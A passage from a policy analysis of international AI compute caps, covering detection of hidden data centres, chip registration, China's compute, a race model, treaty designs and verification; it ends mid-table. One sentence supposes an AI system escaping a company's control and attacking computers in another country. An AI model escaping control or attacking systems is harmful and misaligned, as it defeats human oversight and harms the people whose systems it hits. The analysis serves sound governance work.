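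The figure also holds only if nobody is trying to hide chips. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues, who are somewhat more optimistic, think intelligence services can probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet. If they are right, searching soon would be easier than searching after governments have a reason to hide chips.

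The level of the cap matters more than this disagreement. Exceeding Aguirre's training limit within a year would take roughly 80,000 H100s, eight times as many as there are in the smallest site that satellites reliably find. His plan's lack of detection measures is therefore less serious than it appears, at least while dangerous systems still need that much compute. A developer could exceed MIRI's cap in a month with 1,000 chips, in a building that looks like a small hotel from above.

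### Whose consent each method needs

Other methods can find smaller groups of chips, but they need more help from the country being searched:

| Method | Who has to agree | What it can find | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody | Sites above about 10 MW | Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Sales records | The sellers and their governments | The first buyers of chips | Resale and later moves |
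| Aircraft and drones | The state that controls the airspace | The same sites in more detail | They see only the outside of a building |
| Electricity records | The local utility | Large, steady users of power | Some factories use power in the same way |
| Inspections | The host state | Chips in a building of any size | Inspectors have to know where to look |

A foreign government can watch the largest data centres by satellite without needing permission. It would still need people who can interpret the images, and few analysts have published their methods. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the imagery, and the research company SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately.

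Sales records come closest to Aguirre's idea of verification by a handful of companies. Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro could provide several years of them without permission from the country hosting the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips through their supply chain instead of hoping to detect secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will let many separate data centres work as one, so a search for a single large building could miss a large training run.

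These records become less useful once a chip changes hands. Chip companies often deliver to a server assembler, which then sells to someone else. In one case described by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the rest reached China. Finding the gap required both the records and a count of the chips on site.

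Aircraft can photograph a site in centimetre detail from several angles. But a state hiding a data centre can refuse to let them fly over it, so they are least useful for checking the states under most suspicion.

An electricity company can see which customers use a lot of power day and night. Customers at the 10 MW level include hundreds of known data centres worldwide, as well as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has millions of commercial customers that use about 0.1 MW. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to sites with unusually high consumption, perhaps including every aluminium smelter. A foreign agency would need the utility's data to list all these sites and the government's permission to visit them.

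Inspections are the most reliable method once someone has a lead, because a data centre is unmistakable from the inside. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could begin with today's technology, by counting the chips and installing cameras. However, the host state has to let them in. Whistleblowers can sometimes supply the lead without government permission, but a small site has few employees, and the host state's laws determine how much they risk by talking.

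The smaller the group of chips, then, the more a search depends on the host country's cooperation. A willing host's police can find chips that a private company has hidden, but other countries would still wonder whether the government was hiding some of its own. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty barriers. They warn that these barriers may cause a search to fail before the technical limits do, which seems likely between countries that distrust each other.

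### Registering and moving the chips

MIRI's draft would make countries declare their chips and gather them in places that inspectors can watch. It applies to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this size because few individuals own so much hardware and because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Their estimate assumes faster, 8-bit arithmetic, and it rises to about five years under the assumptions in the table of data-centre sizes.

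Each country would have 120 days to find all its clusters and give an international technical body a register of them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The country would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction, so nobody could report a chip as scrap and then repair it.

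Large data centres could stay where they are, with cameras, inspectors and other monitoring added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them to a monitored site. They would still own the chips and could use them over a network for permitted work, much as cloud customers do now. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperated.

Scher and colleagues would start with the biggest clusters. Monitoring would cover those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. This order makes sense because a few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips and are the easiest to find. The smallest clusters would take up to two years, but the draft agreement sets a deadline of 120 days. Two years looks more realistic, and a government that agreed to the shorter deadline could miss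 it without hiding anything.

The plan relies on domestic authorities for most of the work below 1,000. They can require owners to report, question technicians and dealers, and pose as buyers to catch smugglers. Scher and colleagues note that sovereignty concerns would make it hard for foreign agencies to run such sting operations.

### What this asks of countries with few chips

Three standard servers with eight H100s each, all in one building, would exceed MIRI's threshold. A country whose only AI cluster was three such servers in a university basement would therefore have to find them, register them, report on them every three months and let inspectors in. It would also have to house them at a monitored site. Building a site for 24 chips would make little sense, so the practical choice would be to send them to one in another country and let the university use them remotely, although that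 country could then cut off the university's access.

Some governments would lack the staff and expertise even to list the chips in their countries. The technical body could help with the search, and the larger powers could pay for it. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering access to AI infrastructure, for permitted uses, as a reward to countries that join.

Under a higher cap, most of these countries would not have to do any of this. About 18% of AI compute is outside the United States and China. If that share held at the end of 2025, it amounted to roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents. At most 36 other countries could each have had 100,000, and the real number was probably far lower because the chips are concentrated in fewer places. Malaysia is one of the exceptions. One data centre there, DayOne Nusajaya, has a capacity of 473 MW, the fifth largest that Epoch AI has recorded.

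Scher and Thiergart observe that verification is easier when fewer governments host chips, and suggest that export controls could help keep that number low. Governments that want their own data centres would have reason to resent being kept out, and each year of chip sales would make the number harder to limit.

Finding existing chips for a cap at Aguirre's level requires the cooperation of at least the United States and China, which together host about four-fifths of AI compute, and of the few other countries, such as Malaysia, that have enough chips to exceed the cap. Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and the main server makers would have to open their sales records, and Google and Amazon would have to account for the chips they design for themselves. MIRI's cap would require nearly every country with a data centre to cooperate.

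## Bringing in China, which makes its own chips

Most governments that rejected a compute cap would soon run short of new AI chips, because the suppliers could stop selling to them. China would not, because its own companies design AI processors, manufacture them and make their memory. Those companies answer to Beijing, and Chinese developers build models close to the best American ones, so a limit enforced by suppliers is weakest in the country most able to compete with the United States.

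### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up the chips available to Chinese companies from four sources:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 900,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
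| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 190,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's stock. A colleague separately estimated it from the computing that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same number. That agreement is encouraging, but one news report can still change the figures substantially. ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 when prosecutors accused executives of the server maker Supermicro of a plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

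About two-thirds of this compute comes from foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's. The largest part is rented abroad, much of it in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this rented compute for large training runs, given the delay in sending data over such distances. That doubt seems overstated, because the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with one another inside the data centre, and a developer can send the training data in advance.

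The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to cut off this supply. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the Commerce Department also added seven Southeast Asian organisations to its Entity List on November 23, including Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for. If these measures work, Chinese companies will depend much more on the chips China can make.

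Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output this year will therefore come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference at roughly 25 times.

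The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. About a third of the chips Huawei makes this year will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out by the end of the year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, also lacks the most advanced lithography machines, and China probably will not have its own until after 2030. Until then, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

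China is not short of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. This gap is much smaller than the one in AI chips.

### What one Chinese site could do

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite images of the site and estimated its power capacity from the number and size of its cooling units. They found four buildings suited to AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 MW. They concluded that three of the buildings were in use, because water vapour over a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around the fans suggested that the equipment was running.

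They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They arrived at about 113,000 chips with the power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

These figures show that China is far behind in compute, but a cap is a fixed number, and a country can be far behind and still exceed it. At 40% utilisation, Chinese chips would reach Aguirre's training limit of 10^27 FLOP in the following times:

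| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger today | 81,000 | About a year |
| Huawei's 2026 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 | 8 months |
| All of Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 33 days |
| All compute available to Chinese companies | 2.8 million | 10 days |

The last two rows are only a guide to scale, because no developer could use all those chips for one training run. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably spend more time idle. But even if every time in the table doubled, China could still break the cap with chips it designed and manufactured itself. Horinger would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than nine hours.

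Foreign suppliers can therefore slow China but can't hold it below a cap. Only the Chinese government could do that.

For now, China is not supplying other countries with chips that would help them avoid a cap. In September Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips around the world because Chinese demand exceeded its supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If its production ever exceeded that demand, Huawei could become the alternative supplier that governments outside an agreement currently lack.

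### The race problem

Beijing and Washington would each decide whether to limit their developers based partly on what they expect the other to do. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a country gains 1 if it alone develops AI without a limit, because it wins the race, and the other country loses 1. If both race, neither can expect to win. A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, costs each country 10. The chance of one is 15% if a single country races and 22.5% if both do, since competition leaves less time for safety. The expected results for the United States are then:

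| | China limits | China does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits** | 0 | −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 |
| **United States does not limit** | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −2.25 |

If China limits its developers, the United States does best by limiting its own, because winning is not worth a 15% chance of catastrophe. If China races, the United States does slightly better by racing too, because limiting alone would remove only a third of the danger and lose it the race. China faces the same choice with the roles reversed, so it is stable for both countries to limit or for both to race, since neither gains by changing course alone. With these numbers, the United States should limit if it thinks the chance that China will comply is above one in three.

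The answer changes with how dangerous a government thinks AI is. In each row below, the chance of catastrophe is half as high again if both countries race:

| Chance of catastrophe if one country races | Best choice if China limits | Best choice if China races | Confidence in China's compliance needed to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | Race | No amount is enough |
| 11% | Limit | Race | Above 82% |
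| 15% | Limit | Race | Above 33% |
| 30% | Limit | Limit | None |

The values are invented, and the ratio between them matters as much as the probabilities. A government that thought a catastrophe was a hundred times worse than losing the race, rather than ten times, would limit compute at a 3% chance of catastrophe, whatever its rival did. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and consider this unacceptable whatever the country might gain.

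Better inspections help most in the middle two rows, where both governments want a limit but each fears that the other will cheat. The 5% row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would race regardless of what the other did, even though both would be better off if neither raced. A deal could still work there if each side could detect a violation quickly and lift its own limit before the cheater got far ahead. A government that saw no danger would have nothing to gain from such a deal and would want something else in return for signing.

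In practice, the two governments may be in different rows. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a Carnegie Endowment discussion by Leicht and Singer (2026), suggests that China's position could change once its companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, evidence of danger could do more to bring China in than any concession the United States could offer. The model above also treats the two countries as equals, but the United States is ahead and may be able to maintain a limit of its own for a while.

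### Starting at home

The disagreement over a limit in the United States alone is mostly about how much time it would gain. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. They expect a pause by both countries to last longer, but think that without enforcement elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

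Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, are more optimistic. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the American lead at four to eight months, close to MIRI's figure. But it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms discovered in the United States. If American models were weaker, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

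The plan could start with a temporary pause. After that, companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. This rule would limit how companies divide their compute, whereas a cap limits the total that goes into a model. Chinese developers could still learn from the existing models that American companies sell access to, but they would soon run out of new abilities to copy.

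Lifland and colleagues give several other reasons for the United States to start with a domestic limit. China might follow the example, since it also wants AI development to be safe. American regulators would gain experience useful for a later agreement. American companies could spend the time improving their security, which is currently too weak to keep out the intelligence services of a major country. If a company races ahead with poor security, China may steal its best model soon after it is built. And if China came close to overtaking the United States, the United States could lift the limit.

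The essay *America First* extends the argument about copying to ask whether an American slowdown, without a treaty, could be nearly as effective as a global one. It acknowledges that this is speculation. Nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American models, and Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American developers now use. The essay proposes measuring this dependence before relying on it, which is sensible because the whole case for a US-only limit depends on how large it is.

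China's shortage of compute would not guarantee the extra time. Horinger would take about a year to reach Aguirre's limit, but a Chinese company that could link 300,000 H100-equivalents would take just over three months. Chinese companies rent more than three times that many abroad, so an American cap would last longer if the remote-access rule succeeded. China's main handicap during a pause would be a lack of knowledge, which its researchers could overcome sooner than expected.

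The compute figures support the claim that the United States could recover. Rhodium Group expects American compute in 2027 to be seven to twelve times what Chinese companies have, depending on US policy. With that much hardware, American developers could speed up again quickly. Beijing would know this, and might see an American pause as something Washington could end whenever it wanted.

A domestic limit is therefore a reasonable first step. But Lifland and colleagues themselves think it would provide at most a year or so of extra time unless China independently adopted similar rules, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

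### Chips as a threat and as an offer

If China would not follow an American example, the United States could try to bargain. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. The most direct way to throttle it would be to cut off the foreign chips and rented compute that Chinese developers rely on.

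Rhodium Group has estimated what such a policy might achieve. In one scenario the United States enforces its controls strictly, stops smuggling and remote access, and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. In the other it takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent compute through the big American cloud companies. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies:

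| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls would roughly double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times, so the threat is serious in the near term. By 2030, the threat's strength would depend mostly on China's own factories. This supports Goldstein and Salib's approach, but only if the United States uses the threat soon, because if China could make enough of its own chips, it would have little reason to give anything up for American ones.

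The threat could also fail. China could refuse the deal and accept the loss, and the United States would then have to carry out the threat. With a twelfth of American compute, China would be well behind in the race but would still have more than enough chips to break Aguirre's cap. Throttling therefore could not replace a limit, though it might persuade Beijing to accept one.

The opposing view is that export controls give the United States little leverage over China, and recent events give it some support. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was willing to license H200s, but China had ordered few because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A government that turns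 down that much computing power to become self-sufficient may not concede much to get the offer back.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to replace American chips. Controls could also make China more suspicious of safety talks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants the two governments to keep these talks separate from their economic disputes and not use existential risks as leverage.

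However, Chinese companies seem to want American compute despite their government's indifference. They rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, and smugglers take large risks to supply them with more. Huawei cannot meet demand even at home. American compute is therefore probably worth something in a negotiation, though less than the shortage alone would suggest.

Rented compute would be a better offer than chips because the United States could withdraw it. If China accepted a million H200s, signed an agreement and later broke it, the United States could not take the chips back, but an American cloud company could cut off a rented cluster the same day. Beijing might not want rented compute for that reason, since it would leave Chinese developers dependent on the country they were trying to catch up with.

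American advocates of a slowdown face a further difficulty, because many of them also want controls to preserve the American lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. According to Rhodium Group, this camp reasons that if very powerful AI is dangerous enough to justify a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down too, and controls are the way to slow it. But controls that protect a permanent American lead can't be traded away, and Goldstein and Salib think China will reject a permanent American lead. Washington would have to choose between keeping that lead and offering to lift the controls in exchange for China's agreement.

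### What Chinese officials and experts have said

Chinese President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety when he met President Trump in Shenzhen on November 19. He said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against security risks" and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

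But when American company leaders called for slowing AI development in September, China's foreign ministry described the calls by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think this response partly reflected fierce opposition to the idea of the United States containing China's economic development, and that it may not be permanent. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back Chinese technology. According to *America First*, Chinese leaders have also publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI.

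A compute cap could favor American companies even if it were the same for every country. If it were set just above what they have already used, they could keep their best models, and China could not build anything better. A low cap would be more equal in this respect but harder to verify. China could reasonably ask for something in return for accepting a limit while it was behind, and relief from chip controls would be an obvious request.

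Chinese experts have examined the American proposals in more detail than the foreign ministry's reply might suggest. An analysis from Fudan University's centre for AI governance describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown or pause to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. It notes the strict limitations Anthropic attached, including its warning that a pause by only one laboratory would achieve much less. The same reasoning applies to countries, and Beijing could use it to insist that any limit also bind the United States.

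### The calls for a slowdown in September

In the United States, pressure for a slowdown came first from inside AI companies. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems do themselves. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later recommended using the government's talks with China to draw up joint guidelines for the risks of rapid progress and to prepare ways to verify them.

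On September 12 Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Huang had argued against a slowdown two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

The companies had not agreed on what to limit. Leicht and Singer point out that a slower pace could mean a threshold for what models can do, a rule about how companies use their compute, or a shift of staff and money from building new models to running existing ones. Amodei suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies to check compliance. Even if every company agreed, the government might first have to make sure that competition law allowed them to coordinate. It would then have to write the rule into law to bind any company that changed its mind, but Trump indicated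 that he was not interested.

The September calls suggest that several of the companies a cap would restrain might accept some form of limit, at least if it also bound their competitors. But they aren't evidence of support for a fixed limit on compute, since a company could slow its research in other ways while still building larger clusters.

### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

In 2026, the United States and China agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the two leaders' agenda by the time Xi visited Washington in late September. The Center for American Progress urged American officials to raise a slowdown at the September AI meeting, because important groups might not take the idea seriously until at least one of the governments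 did. It argued that a deal would have to serve both countries' interests but wouldn't require them to trust each other.

The summit ended with an agreement to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on communication in military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. An incident channel could help if, say, an AI system escaped from a company's control and attacked computers in the other country, but it would not stop anyone from training a larger system.

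Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, a few days after the United States announced the remote-access rule. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general call for human control but not this military commitment. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the result more broadly, as an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

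None of these commitments limits compute. The military agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could comply with it while training a model of any size. The incident channel deals with accidents after they happen. A promise to keep AI under human control might one day justify a cap, but it includes no figure and no way to verify compliance with one.

The two governments also left Shenzhen without settling their dispute over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new American chip restrictions to test the improvement in relations. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*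 (2026). His objection would cover a worldwide cap, though he has been willing to make narrower agreements directly with China. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

China is very unlikely to limit its own developers unless the United States does the same, so bringing China in requires the consent of both governments. The Chinese government would then have to impose the limit on at least SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, and Huawei, which designs most of China's AI chips and runs some of its largest data centres.

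## What an agreement between governments must contain

Even if the United States and China both wanted a limit, they would have to agree on what each was promising, how each could check on the other, and what would happen if one of them cheated.

### Four designs

The oldest of four published designs is Miotti's 2023 treaty text. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* covers the subject in two short lists, which are the third and fourth steps of its example. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The fourth is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes after reviewing earlier plans. It is looser than a fixed cap because it would allow a model above the threshold if auditors found the risk acceptable.

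| | Miotti | Aguirre | MIRI | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | Any two states that ratify | The US, China and other states with advanced chip factories | The US and China | Must include the US and China |
| Who sets the limit | The treaty text | A new agency and the signatories | The treaty text | National AI safety institutes |
| Who changes it | A yearly conference, later an agency | The agency | A technical body for 30 days, then the US and China jointly | The institutes |
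| Who inspects | An agency that members would negotiate later | The agency, through reports from the chips | The technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors | The institutes, perhaps with an international body for site visits |
| What triggers a response | Suspected development of dangerous AI | Not stated | Credible evidence of a banned activity | An audit that finds unacceptable risk |
| Penalty | A report to the UN Security Council | None stated for members | Loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage or military action | A pause that the developer's own government enforces |

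Miotti's draft would enter into force 60 days after a second country ratified it. Two countries with no AI data centres could therefore bring it into force without binding any of the leading developers. Its only response to a suspected violation is a report to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto action against themselves.

Aguirre's founding group is better chosen, although, read literally, it excludes the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines but has no advanced chip factory. His signatories would hold their chip companies to rules at least as strict as the American ones. The chips would report their use directly to the agency as well as to their owners. This would need much less inspection than MIRI's plan, but it depends on hardware that rival governments could not yet trust.

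The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on national institutes that test AI models, and the American and British institutes have already tested models together. But an institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so China would have to accept an American finding that an American model was safe. China also has no such official institute, although five Chinese organisations together do similar work.

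### The essential terms

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares a compute limit with a tax system. The tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for underpayment. People ignore a code that nobody enforces, enforcement without audits invites hidden evasion, and auditors without a clear code cannot tell what counts as a violation. By this reasoning, a cap between rival governments needs four terms: a common limit with a rule for counting, a declaration of chips, checks by each side on the other, and a response to breaches.

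The counting rule has to cover different number formats. MIRI's draft counts every training run both as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations and as the plain number of operations in the format the developer used. The higher figure applies, so a developer could not get under the limit just by changing the format. Suppose a 32-bit operation is worth two 16-bit operations and an 8-bit operation is worth half of one. A run of 6 × 10^23 operations at 32 bits would count as 1.2 × 10^24, which is over MIRI's limit. A run of 1.2 × 10^24 operations at 8 bits would also count as 1.2 × 10^24, because the plain number is higher.

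Each government would also have to declare its chips so that the other knew how much computing it needed to account for. MIRI would extend the declaration to chip factories. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the two leading powers could cap yearly production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips before withdrawing from the agreement.

Checks are of little use unless governments can respond in time. MIRI's draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's training limit in three days, so an illegal run could finish before the answer was due. MIRI's procedure is therefore too slow to stop such a run, though one run would probably not be a disaster because MIRI set its limit with a wide safety margin. At Aguirre's limit, even 100,000 H100s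 would need 290 days, which leaves time for diplomacy.

MIRI's voting rule is a more serious problem. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus, including when it finds a country in violation or orders a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, MIRI's model for these inspections, avoids this problem by letting any member demand an inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it.

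MIRI's draft partly makes up for this flaw by giving both countries a permanent right to inspect declared sites and letting each keep its own intelligence operation. But its formal procedures could work only against third countries. A better rule for two rivals would let an inspection go ahead unless both object.

### Terms that only some designs include

Of the four designs, only MIRI's would restrict research. The restrictions would cover more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips, since advances in these areas would let developers do more under the same limit or hide their training more easily. Inspectors could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of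 them. They concede that a small group using ordinary computers would be harder to notice. A research ban might make a cap last longer, but governments could agree on and verify a cap without banning research.

Under Miotti's draft, member governments would work in good faith towards sharing the benefits of safe AI. They would also have to prepare and rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run or withdrawing a dangerous model. The rehearsals would be useful under any agreement, because a government that had never tried to stop a large run might not know whether it could. The promise to share benefits is too vague to win over a reluctant country, but a specific offer might persuade one.

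The terms can also be split among several agreements. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1950s, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and agreed on large cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons only in 1991. MIRI likewise expects separate agreements to cover different parts of its plan.

Scholefield and colleagues review work by some researchers who doubt that any binding treaty is feasible soon and who instead recommend voluntary standards and declarations that existing organisations could coordinate. These could produce a common way of counting FLOP, which a cap will need anyway, but they are much less likely to give foreign inspectors access to data centres.

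### Why company reports are not enough

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a reporting system similar to Aguirre's idea. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check the notification before providing them. The board considers this technically feasible and notes that only a few players would have to take part because the industry is concentrated.

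Such a system could catch a developer that was hiding a run from its own government, but it would not help if the government itself was cheating. If Washington secretly allowed an American company to exceed the limit, the reports on that company's chips would come from Nvidia and American data-centre operators, which must obey American law. A secret order could require them to leave the run out. Beijing would expect this, and Washington would have the same doubts about reports from Huawei.

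Company reports are still useful because a rival government could compare them with its own evidence. A false sales record would be risky if foreign inspectors could count the chips where they were delivered. Without such evidence, a report shows only what the company's home government is willing to let it disclose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also concluded that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

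### Intelligence and inspectors

Each government would start with what it can observe without permission. Arms-control treaties call this "national technical means", which includes satellites and intercepted communications. MIRI's draft borrows a Cold War rule under which each side promises not to interfere with the other's monitoring or conceal anything to defeat it. The technical body would give the United States and China all the information it received, so that neither had to rely on the body's judgement.

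Inspectors would then visit the declared sites. They made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, the treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Under an earlier treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles coming out, but could not enter the factories. Inspectors could similarly measure a data centre's power, heat and network traffic from outside.

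The International Atomic Energy Agency shows that this kind of monitoring can work on a large scale. It monitors nuclear sites around the world with more than 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, question the staff, and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of chip use. Most of these companies already log their experiments and computing jobs, so little new technology would be needed. Sceptics of a slowdown argue that governments would refuse any monitoring that could leak trade secrets. The essay replies that rival states can already steal these secrets fairly easily.

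That reply overlooks that a company can at least try to stop a thief, but would have to let an inspector in. Lifland and colleagues want American companies to use a slowdown to improve their security, and showing their code to Chinese officials would undo part of that work. A compute cap needs less access than the general slowdown the essay describes. Inspectors would have to know how many chips a site had and how much computing went into each model, but they often wouldn't need to see the code.

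### Checking what the chips did

The number of chips at a site limits how much computing it could have done, but does not show what the computing was for. Scher and Thiergart describe a system for checking this, in which the operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and a verifier reruns part of that work on other machines and compares the results. The operator must then show that the remaining time on its chips was too short for an illegal training run.

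The cost of this check depends heavily on the level of the cap. At 40% utilisation, a run at Aguirre's limit takes about 690 million chip-hours, meaning hours of work by a single H100. A run at MIRI's limit takes about 690,000. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the verifier reruns jobs of equal size, and a rerun always exposes a false entry, the numbers are:

| Limit | Share of the register the operator would have to falsify | Random jobs needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
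|---|---|---|
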